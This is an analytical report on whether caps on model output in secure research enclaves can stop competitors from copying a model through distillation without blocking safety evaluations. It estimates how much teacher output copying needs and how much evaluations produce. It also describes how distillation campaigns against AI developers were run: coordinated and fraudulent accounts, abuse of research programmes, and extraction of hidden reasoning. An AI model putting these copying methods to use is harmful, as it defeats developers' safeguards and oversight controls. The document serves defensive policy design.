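# Research output volumes and distillation: can a limit on model outputs allow one and block the other?

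## What a limit on model outputs counts

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains some of the teacher's skills. The usual method for language models is supervised fine-tuning, in which someone collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student further on the prompt-answer pairs. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories distil their models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation becomes a problem when a competitor does it without permission, because the competitor's student can gain the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the original cost, and probably without the developer's safeguards.

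Copying a model through distillation requires only its outputs and the computing power to train on them. According to *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the student model's abilities depend in part on how many outputs the copier obtains. A limit on outputs might therefore hinder copying, but it might also hinder outside safety researchers, who need outputs too, sometimes a great many.

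### Why developers let researchers in

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and lets others only send it prompts. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, traced this practice to commercial concerns and fear of misuse, and pointed out that outsiders may therefore lack the access that important safety research requires. Developers have reasons to give them more. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British security think tank RUSI, list independent confirmation of the developer's own tests, extra testing capacity and the discovery of risks that an internal team under commercial pressure might miss. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit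 to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", which nobody has yet defined. However, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes as legitimate the concerns that wider access raises about users' privacy, the security of the system and the value of the owner's intellectual property.

An enclave is meant to satisfy both sides. It is a closed computing environment where outside researchers can use a model but cannot take its weights, and where someone can check what they export. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the procedure in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written on behalf of Tinfoil, a company that supplies enclaves. The auditor provides a test, consisting of a dataset and the code to run it, and the developer provides the weights. The test runs inside the enclave, both parties receive cryptographic proof of exactly which program ran,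 and the auditor receives the results of the agreed computation. A design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, adds controls on exported data and lets the auditor record some of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

This deals with the theft of weights but, by itself, does much less about distillation, because someone can copy a model using only its answers. Hurel and colleagues list distillation among the risks of query access, the shallowest kind of access, in which an evaluator sends prompts and reads replies.

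### One transcript, two uses

An evaluator might give a model 1,000 programming problems, save its worked solutions, then score them and report how well the model programs. The saved file pairs prompts with answers, which is the format used for supervised fine-tuning, so someone trying to copy the model could train on it with hardly any preparation.

More specialized requests also serve both research and copying. Researchers often ask a strong model to grade another model's answers and explain the grades. Copiers do the same, since the explanations show how the stronger model judges quality. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every copying method in its brief also has benign uses, and that this makes detection hard.

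Anthropic says copiers give themselves away by sending variations of one harmless-looking prompt tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The coordinated accounts are a useful clue, but the rest of the description fits a large benchmark fairly well, since a benchmark is also a long series of similar prompts about one skill. A research affiliation is weak evidence of genuine research, because Anthropic names security research programmes among the routes that copiers most often exploit to open fraudulent accounts. If neither the prompts nor the affiliation can separate research from copying, the natural next step is to try a limit on quantity.

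### Calls, prompts and tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. An exchange is one request to a model and the model's reply. A limit can count either, and providers already count both in the rate limits on their APIs, the interfaces through which other programs call a model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count usage differently. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits per minute for requests, input tokens and output tokens. OpenAI limits requests and tokens, by the minute and by the day, and blocks the user once any one limit is reached. For example, twenty tiny requests exhaust a limit of twenty requests per minute even if they use few tokens. Google usually counts requests and *input* tokens, so its token limit does not directly restrict how much the model writes.

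These are also limits on speed, which suits a provider that has to share its servers among users. A copier who is willing to wait can still collect many outputs under them. An allowance of 10,000 output tokens per minute adds up to 14.4 million tokens a day.

A limit on calls also ignores length. A thousand calls might return a thousand single-letter answers to a multiple-choice test, or a thousand solutions of 20,000 tokens each, for a total of 20 million tokens. Reports of copying also seldom make clear what they count as a call. Anthropic put three campaigns at over 16 million "exchanges" without defining the word. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) write "exchanges/requests", as though the two were the same. They probably are, but if an exchange meant a whole conversation, an AI agent that called the model 50 times during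 one task would have made one exchange instead of 50, and any estimate based on the 16 million figure would change.

### Describing the copier

It helps to specify what sort of copier the limit has to stop. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-part description, written (*Q*, *D*, *P*).

*Q* is the query budget, the total number of calls the copier can make to the model. *D* is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the copier has to send. Earlier work tended to treat these as one number, with each prompt sent exactly once. Libon and colleagues separate them because money and the provider's quotas limit the number of calls, while the number of prompts is limited by the difficulty of producing good ones in bulk. If *Q* is larger than *D*, the copier can ask for several answers to the same prompt, and if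 *Q* is smaller, some prompts must go unused. In both cases the copier may spread the calls unevenly across prompts. Work on the copier's own machines, such as discarding bad answers or training the student, doesn't count toward either budget, since the provider has no control over it.

*P* is the interface profile: what the copier can send to the model and see of its output. It covers three stages.

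- **Input.** The prompt, and perhaps also a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), settings that control randomness, a chosen opening for the model's answer, or a conversation that builds up over several calls.
- **Processing by the provider.** Filters that remove parts of an answer, a maximum length, or the replacement of the model's reasoning with a summary.
- **Output.** The text itself, and possibly tool calls or token probabilities, which show how likely the model thought each possible next token was.

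The profile affects how much a copier learns from each token. Token probabilities carry more information than the chosen tokens alone, so many providers have restricted them. An enclave may lift that restriction because deeper research needs the richer outputs. Activations carry even more information. Two projects with the same token allowance can therefore pose quite different risks.

*Q* is easy to control because the enclave can count calls. *P* is a design decision. *D* is harder to control because outsiders bring their own prompts. An enclave could cap the number of distinct prompts, but that would leave repeated sampling of the same prompts unrestricted. None of the three parts measures volume, because the number of tokens also depends on the length of the answers.

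### Fifty turns

With agents, even the word "token" is ambiguous. An agent might work on a task for 50 turns. At each turn, the model writes 500 tokens, perhaps a short plan and a command, and a tool returns 1,500 tokens, such as the contents of a file or an error message. Not counting the opening instruction, each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and the model rereads the whole record at every new turn.

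The model has nothing to re-read on turn 1. It re-reads 2,000 tokens on turn 2, 4,000 on turn 3, and 98,000 on turn 50. The total over the 50 turns is 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2,000 × 1,225 = 2,450,000 tokens.

| What the meter counts | One 50-turn run |
|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 50 |
| Distinct task prompts | 1 |
| Tokens the model writes | 25,000 |
| Tokens in the transcript, tool results included | 100,000 |
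| Input tokens the model processes, re-reading included | 2,450,000 |

A cap of "10 million tokens" therefore allows 400 such runs if it counts what the model writes, 100 if it counts transcripts, and four if it counts input. The gap widens as tasks get longer. At 100 turns, the output and transcript counts double, while the input count roughly quadruples to 9.9 million.

Real agents show the same effect. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks used on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task, mostly because the model kept receiving the same context. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), a coding-agent run processed about 186 million tokens, of which only 13 million were new content.

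The smallest of the three counts, the tokens that the model writes and the copier can read and keep, matters most for copying. A student trained on such a transcript usually learns to predict the 500 tokens the teacher wrote at each turn. A copier would also want the tool results as context, but they come from a file system or a compiler and contain none of the teacher's skill. The 2.45 million input tokens are the same 100,000 read over and over, so they measure computing work.

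Input counts also change for reasons unrelated to copying. Many providers cache, or store, context that the model has already read, and Anthropic leaves cached input out of its limit. With perfect caching, the counted input in the example would fall from 2.45 million tokens to 98,000. Trimming old context also lowers the count. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of such trimming, includes a run that cut the context whenever it passed 15,000 tokens. If the agent in the example did that and still took its 50 turns, its input would drop below 700,000 tokens, and the model would still write 25,000.

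A cap on spending has the same problem. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* weights cached input, fresh input and output at 1 : 2 : 12, in line with one model's list prices. At those weights, output makes up only about a tenth of the cost of the 50-turn run.

Many current models reason in text before they answer, and users may never see that text. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), which compares coding agents across programming languages, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for these hidden tokens without showing them. A meter could therefore record 25,000 output tokens when the user has seen only 10,000. The hidden reasoning is valuable to someone copying the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation that set out to extract it. Anthropic also measures its defences by how much reasoning is extracted,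 and Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a 10- to 100-fold fall in the "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". If an enclave shows researchers the full reasoning, all of it should count toward the limit.

### Whose limit, and where it applies

A limit also has to apply to a particular person, project or organisation. Anthropic sets its API limits for a whole organisation (*Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*), and Google sets them for each project. Inside an enclave, ten colleagues with 5 million tokens each can put 50 million in one folder, even though a limit per person looks fair. A limit per project fits the way researchers plan their work, though a team with two projects can pool the results. A copier can keep adding to a dataset each time a monthly limit resets, so 10 million tokens a month becomes 120 million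 a year. Monthly figures are useful for noticing a sudden change in behaviour, but to restrain copying, the limit has to cover the total that people who can share files are able to gather while the model is still worth copying.

The last choice is whether to measure generated or exported volume. Generated volume is all the tokens the model writes for a project, wherever they are kept. Exported volume is the project material that leaves the enclave. Suppose researchers run the 50-turn task 1,000 times, and the model writes 25 million tokens. They export a table of scores and 20 complete transcripts. The transcripts contain 2 million tokens, of which the model wrote 500,000, or 2% of the 25 million it generated.

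A cap on the volume of outputs generated would restrict the research itself, while a cap on the volume exported restricts what could reach a student model outside, provided that the export checks work and nobody can train a student inside and take the trained model out. The same project can generate an enormous volume and export very little, so either figure is a poor guide to the other.

For these reasons, each volume from here on has a unit and a note on whether it includes input. The run above, for example, is "25,000 tokens of model output, input excluded".

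## Estimating how much output is enough to copy a model

A developer has to decide what counts as a copy before it can set a limit below the amount of output that copying takes. A student model needs far less output to copy one skill, such as solving school maths contests almost as well as its teacher, than to match the teacher at everything. The copying threshold is therefore the amount of teacher output needed to bring a given student to a stated level on a stated skill.

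The threshold depends on the skill, the student's starting strength, the quality of the prompts and the interface profile. Most experiments differ in several of these at once, so they don't give a single number, but they do give a range of amounts that were enough in particular cases. Each amount is an upper bound on the threshold for its case, since better prompts might have achieved the same result with less output.

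### A thousand examples for one skill

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) greatly improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000 examples. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters (weights), and the teacher was Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. Each example contained a question, the teacher's written reasoning (its reasoning trace) and the final answer. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

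The student solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME24, a 2024 American contest for strong high-school students, before training and 15 after. When it was also prevented from ending its reasoning early, it solved 17. The teacher solved 18. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so AIME24 scores are noisy, but training also raised the student's score from 84.0% to 92.6% on 500 other maths problems and from 49.0% to 56.6% on 198 PhD-level science questions.

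Converting a number of examples into tokens requires an assumption about the length of each example. When Muennighoff and colleagues made their trained student model think longest, it wrote about 7,300 tokens per AIME problem. Students tend to write traces about as long as those they learn from, so 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per trace seems a reasonable range for this kind of data. At that length, 1,000 traces contain 5 to 10 million tokens of model output, not counting input.

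That figure covers only the 1,000 examples they kept. They chose these after putting 59,029 questions to Gemini, which at the same length means roughly 300 to 600 million output tokens. Some of the selection didn't depend on the traces, such as dropping questions that the untrained student could already solve and spreading the rest over 50 subject areas. But they also favoured questions with long traces, as a sign of difficulty, and a trace's length is unknown until the teacher has generated it. A copier with only 1,000 calls would have to skip that step. In an enclave that limited exports but not generation, a copier could repeat the whole procedure and take out just 5 to 10 million tokens.

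Replacing this selection with 1,000 examples chosen at random, by length alone, or by diversity alone lowered the AIME24 result by around 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. The solutions did not all have to be right, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the selected 1,000 correct.

Two circumstances probably helped such a small set to work. The student was already good at maths, so it mostly had to learn how to work through problems rather than new mathematics. Gemini also showed users its reasoning at the time. Google soon hid it, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the open model Olmo 3, recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The same thousand calls to a model that hides its reasoning would give a copier less to train on.

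### From thousands to millions of examples

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their student, s1, with two other 32-billion-parameter models, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, which were each trained on 17,000 examples but had different teachers. Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME24 and Bespoke-32B scored 63.3%. Without the extra thinking time, s1 scored 50.0%, higher than Sky-T1, after training on a seventeenth as many examples.

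Developers have used much larger training sets for reasoning across many subjects. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, it also released smaller models trained on 800,000 examples. At 5,000 to 10,000 tokens each, that is 4 to 8 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME24 and 62.1% on the science questions, compared with 56.7% and 59.6% for the s1 student at its best. The extra 799,000 examples seem to have produced a moderate gain on those two tests, though the larger set also covers material that neither test measures. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match the larger set. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, with full access to the reasoning, so an outsider might need more examples.

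OpenThoughts3, an open dataset of reasoning traces from 2025, is similar in size, with 1.2 million examples. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning sets generally have around a million prompts, and that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. A copier working at this scale may therefore run out of prompts before it uses up its query budget.

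The largest set on the scale, the one for Olmo 3, contains 20 billion tokens. Lambert says a lab could build such a set from another model's outputs and that making it ten times larger would be "very reasonable".

| Case | Examples | Teacher output, input excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Contest maths: s1, examples kept | 1,000 | 5–10 million tokens |
| Contest maths: Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B | 17,000 each | 85–170 million tokens |
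| Contest maths: s1, everything generated | 59,029 | 300–600 million tokens |
| General reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's distilled models | 800,000 | 4–8 billion tokens |
| General reasoning: OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 6–12 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning set of a whole model: Olmo 3 | 2–4 million | 20 billion tokens |
| The same set made ten times larger | 20–40 million | 200 billion tokens |

All rows use 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per example. For Olmo 3, the token count is known, and the number of examples is calculated from it. The conversion for DeepSeek and OpenThoughts3 could easily be off by a factor of two, because their sets mix short and long answers. That matters little here because the Olmo 3 set is 2,000 to 4,000 times as large as the s1 set.

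### Fewer calls through better prompts

The s1 result suggests that well-chosen prompts can replace a lot of volume. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025) tested this in *BRIDGE* by sending the teacher, GPT-4, only a small share of the questions in each dataset. They used GPT-4's explanations and answers to train a mid-sized model of about 7 billion parameters. That model then taught "tiny" students with fewer than a billion parameters, with no further calls to GPT-4.

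These are the results for the stronger of two mid-sized models, Qwen2.5-7B, after GPT-4 had answered 10% of the questions:

| Test | Before | After | GPT-4 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical concepts | 58.0 | 86.1 | 94.3 | 78% |
| Law | 52.0 | 65.8 | 87.7 | 39% |
| Tone of central-bank statements | 55.3 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 99% |

Some of these budgets are tiny in absolute terms. The law dataset has just over 1,500 questions and the central-bank dataset just over 1,000, so 10% is roughly 150 and 100 calls. About 100 explanations were apparently enough to copy almost all of GPT-4's ability to sort statements into "hawkish", "dovish" and "neutral", though that is a very narrow skill. The medical dataset has over 800,000 questions, so a 10% budget could mean as many as 80,000 calls.

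The student's starting strength mattered as well. The other mid-sized model, Mistral-7B, began at 36.4% on the medical test and reached 56.7% with the same budget, closing 35% of its gap to GPT-4. The tiny students scored between 31% and 36%, where guessing among the four options yields 25%. They may be too small to learn the skill.

The paper's most striking claim is that tiny students averaged 30.3% with 5% of the teacher calls, while tiny students that learned directly from GPT-4 with 100% of the calls averaged about 27%. That is a twentyfold reduction in calls, but neither group learned much. The mid-sized models are better evidence that a copier can learn a lot from few calls.

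Le and colleagues also replaced their chosen prompts with random ones while keeping the budget the same. One tiny student model's score on the medical test fell from 35.6% to 23.5%, another's fell from 33.2% to 29.0%, and the third's hardly changed. Extra calls brought diminishing returns for the mid-sized model, which gained only about four points when the share of questions used rose from 20% to 70%.

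In another of their comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B barely improved on the law test, from 52.0% to 53.2%, when trained on the correct answers to the full training set. It reached 65.8% when trained on GPT-4's explanations for a tenth of the questions. A file of bare answers is probably much less useful to a copier than a far smaller file of worked explanations.

The method needs questions with known answers, and the questions in all three tests have only a few possible answers. It's unclear how much the method would reduce the amount of output needed to copy open-ended work such as long coding tasks. Still, a limit based on how much output a careless copier needs will be too high to stop a careful one.

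### What the reported campaigns took

The largest figures in the debate come from companies that say rivals have copied their models. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies. In June it told two US senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put the Alibaba figure at 151 million for May to July and added new counts for other companies. The two Alibaba figures can't be added together because their periods overlap.

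Comparing these counts with the scale above requires an assumption about how long an exchange is. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and got 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The same assumption gives 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the smallest of Anthropic's counts.

Lambert's range suits long answers with written-out reasoning. It may be much too high for agents, because the model in the 50-turn run described earlier wrote only 500 tokens per call. MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use, so many of its exchanges may have been similarly short. The table shows both conversions.

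| Company and period | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each | Tokens at 500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 75 million |
| Moonshot, reported February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7 billion |
| MiniMax, reported February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 200 million |
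| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 14.4 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 75.5 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 11.5 billion |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 6.1 billion |

The two conversions differ by a factor of 20 to 50, enough to change how a campaign compares with the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are several times the size of that set on Lambert's assumption, but a third of it at 500 tokens each. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the joint advisory from the US agencies describes billions of tokens across millions of interactions since late 2024, which is imprecise enough to fit either conversion. Only Alibaba's later campaign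 exceeds the Olmo 3 set by a wide margin on both.

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published Chen and Zhang's (2026) article on the June accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to curb China's progress.

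China's Ministry of Commerce has also issued a denial. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, it responded to US threats of sanctions by saying that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil Chinese models. If they do, the practice is common, but that has no bearing on whether Anthropic's counts are right.

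### Why the campaigns overstate what copying needs

Even an accurate count of the output a company took doesn't measure how much it needed to copy the model. Some of the traffic wasn't training data. Anthropic says that most of the 3 million exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's replies, at least some of which it saved for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, and several companies had Claude grade answers.

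A company with cheap access also has little reason to stop collecting outputs once it has enough. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59 times as many examples as they used. If Alibaba had been equally selective with its 151 million exchanges, it would have kept about 2.6 million, close to the number of examples in the Olmo 3 set. Nobody outside Alibaba knows what share it actually kept.

Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested. It doesn't say how many, though that number would be more useful for setting a limit than the campaign counts.

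The counts may be too low because some companies buy saved conversations from resellers, and those don't appear as the companies' own traffic. Still, the campaigns are best read as very loose upper bounds on how much output copying needs, and the controlled experiments are more informative.

### How much distillation contributes

People who agree on the counts still disagree about whether the campaigns made much difference. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible impact" on its next major model. This is compatible with the s1 result, in which 1,000 examples greatly improved a student model's contest maths. Lambert was talking about a frontier model that already has most of the skills in question, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues were working on one skill of a much weaker model. The same exchanges could add little to DeepSeek's model and still be very valuable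 to a small group with an open model.

The 150,000 figure is also out of date. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) used it to suggest that DeepSeek had built one of China's strongest models with no more distillation than is normal in the industry. Anthropic has since counted 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The new count doesn't undermine the paper's more general point that policymakers don't know how much distillation contributes and should have it studied before they bring in strong restrictions.

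Lambert argues more broadly that volume is a crude measure of impact. Outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers find hard to predict. Lambert adds that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. If so, a billion tokens from a frontier model might help a copier less than the same amount from a weaker model that anyone can download.

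The copiers seem to disagree. Anthropic says that when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax may have been wrong about what it would gain, but a company with long experience of training models presumably had some reason to switch.

The other sceptical argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Text from another model can't simply replace the student's own attempts. Lambert argues that developers now get a growing share of a model's performance from this stage, so distillation matters less than it used to. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, saying that distilled data mostly gives the student a start and "the real capabilities leaps" come afterwards.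 As evidence, Beren points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning traces to start from. That version was less efficient and behaved a little oddly, but it learned to reason.

Anthropic and the US government take the other side. Anthropic argues that general reasoning drives performance on nearly every task, so a student model that acquires it improves even in areas the copier never asked about. It reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contain little on those subjects. If that is right, an enclave can't make a transcript safe just by keeping sensitive topics out of it.

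The government's claims are broader. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said in April that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The September advisory treats distillation as a critical part of China's AI industrial policy and, CyberScoop reports, bases this on the scale of the campaigns. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a more cautious view from the Brookings Institution that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to the frontier with far less computing power.

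The advisory's inference from scale is weak, because companies can take far more output than they need, and cheap access encourages them to. Anthropic's own experiments are more direct evidence, but without figures it's hard to tell how large the effect is. The sceptics' evidence has gaps too. The R1 experiment shows that a well-equipped lab can do without a teacher, but gives little indication of how much time and computing power a teacher would have saved.

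The short interval between American and Chinese releases doesn't settle whether copying took place either. The Ministry of Commerce cites it as a reason to doubt the accusations, and Lambert thinks that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. But the campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly targeted its older Opus models, which had been available for longer.

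The argument about reinforcement learning is only partly reassuring for someone setting a limit. If distilled text only has to give the student a start, a copier who can do the rest needs less of it. Beren says reinforcement learning can build on "a relatively weak signal". Lambert expects distillation to be most useful when a model moves into a new domain where American labs are far ahead, such as research-level physics. There, he expects a first set of prompts and good answers to get the training going. A lab with a strong reinforcement learning programme might therefore benefit from a few thousand well-chosen transcripts in a field where its own model fails. At 5,000 to 10,000 tokens each, 5,000 transcripts total only 25 to 50 million tokens.

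## Estimating how much output evaluations need

An evaluator mostly wants scores, but the model has to write out every attempt before it can be scored. Anyone who applies to run an evaluation in an enclave should therefore estimate how much text the model will produce.

### Four numbers to multiply

The estimate is a simple product:

**volume = tasks × repeats × settings × tokens per attempt**

A setting is one combination of the things the evaluator varies, such as the model, how long it may reason, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 coding tasks five times each in two settings that differ only in the level of reasoning. If the model writes 25,000 tokens per attempt, as in the 50-turn run described earlier, the evaluation produces 100 × 5 × 2 × 25,000 = 25 million tokens of output. Even this modest evaluation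 produces more text than the 5 to 10 million tokens used to train the s1 student in contest maths.

The evaluator chooses the first three numbers but has to guess the fourth. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, eight models each tried to fix 500 real software bugs four times. A model's longest run on a bug typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Experts' ratings of each bug's difficulty only weakly predicted token use. The models also predicted their own use poorly, and consistently guessed too low. Output was easier to predict than input, which is one more reason to count output. The safest approach is probably to run a small pilot with the model in question, because on the same tasks Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, input included.

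Few evaluations report input and output separately, but *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents behave safely when they help people with everyday tasks, does. Each agent made about 1,000 attempts of 20 turns, for an estimated 50 million output tokens and 100 million input tokens. That comes to 50,000 output tokens per attempt, and 350 million for all seven agents. The estimate may be high, because that many tokens would cost $1,050 for Claude Haiku 4.5 at the listed prices, while the paper reports a cost of $500.

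### Why one attempt per task is rarely enough

Models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an evaluator makes *n* independent attempts and a share *p* of them pass, the 95% margin of error on the pass rate is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a pass rate of 50%, this gives:

| Attempts | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 percentage points |
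| 100 | ±10 |
| 500 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts, and so four times as much output.

Repeating tasks reduces only the error that comes from the model's randomness, while adding new tasks also reduces the error that comes from the choice of tasks. For example, if a model always solves half of an evaluator's 100 tasks and always fails the rest, running the full set 50 times gives a score of 50% every time, and the evaluator still doesn't know how the model would do on other tasks.

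Small differences on leaderboards are often within the margin of error. One test on *HAL*, Princeton University's public leaderboard for AI agents, has only 50 software tasks, and its top three entries solved 72%, 68% and 68% of them. At those pass rates, the margin of error for a single run is about 13 points, so a two-task lead is weak evidence that the top entry is better.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

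HAL also offers some of the best published figures on the volume of a large evaluation. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 rollouts, or complete attempts by an agent at a task, for 9 models on 9 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The rollouts cost about $40,000 and produced logs with about 2.5 billion tokens of "language model calls". Dividing these totals gives:

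- 2.5 billion ÷ 21,730 ≈ 115,000 tokens per rollout
- 2.5 billion ÷ 9 ≈ 280 million tokens per model
- $40,000 ÷ 21,730 ≈ $1.84 per rollout

Much of the total comes from testing models under several settings. The team tested three of the nine models at two levels of reasoning, making twelve versions, and used more than one scaffold for some benchmarks. It completed 186 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, averaging 117 rollouts each, and ran most combinations only once. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, and Kapoor and colleagues say they couldn't afford the repeats needed to calculate margins of error. Repeating the evaluation properly, with five attempts per task, would have produced about 12.5 billion tokens.

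Kapoor and colleagues don't specify whether the 2.5 billion tokens include input. The phrase "language model calls" suggests that they count both prompts and replies, but the average cost of $16 per million tokens suggests that they leave out much of the text that agents reread at every turn. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Every other model on the price list cost $15 or less per million output tokens, and usually far less for input. Since agents mostly process input, a full count should have given a much lower average.

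The amount the models wrote is therefore uncertain. If the logs count each transcript roughly once, and the model wrote a quarter of it as in the 50-turn run, the nine models wrote about 625 million tokens, or about 70 million per model and 29,000 per rollout.

The team published full traces of all the rollouts on Princeton's site, including every call to a model, and the collection has since grown to 26,597 rollouts. The files are encrypted to keep web crawlers from accidentally adding the benchmark answers to training data, but the same page provides the decryption script, so anyone can train on the traces. This was reasonable because the public could already use the models and the traces are useful to other researchers. Publishing full traces would need more careful thought if an enclave gave access to an unreleased model, or to reasoning that the public can't see.

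### Longer runs in 2026

Evaluators have since given agents far more room to work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran six models on five benchmarks with unusually large token budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, list the number of tasks and the most tokens an agent could use on each attempt, counting input, output and reasoning:

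| Benchmark | Tasks | Cap per attempt | Maximum for one attempt at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 10 million | 860 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 30 million | 3 billion |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 120 million |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 5 million | 500 million |
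| **All five** | **398** | | **5.48 billion** |

Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right and five times without it. The maximum is therefore 5.48 billion × 5 × 2 = 54.8 billion tokens per model, or about 329 billion for all six.

Actual use was lower because many attempts ended early. An agent stopped once it was told its answer was right, and the software ended attempts in which the agent kept submitting the same answer. Output was only 1% of all tokens processed in the 50-turn run. At that share, the maximum would be about 550 million output tokens per model. The share is probably higher on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model has no tools and mostly reasons.

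AISI's cybersecurity tests use even longer runs. The 71 tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. With five attempts per task and a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, they could use up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the average run on a subset of these challenges cost about $10. If output tokens cost $10 per million, as GPT-5's did, a $10 run can include at most a million of them. On that assumption, the 355 attempts contain at most 355 million output tokens.

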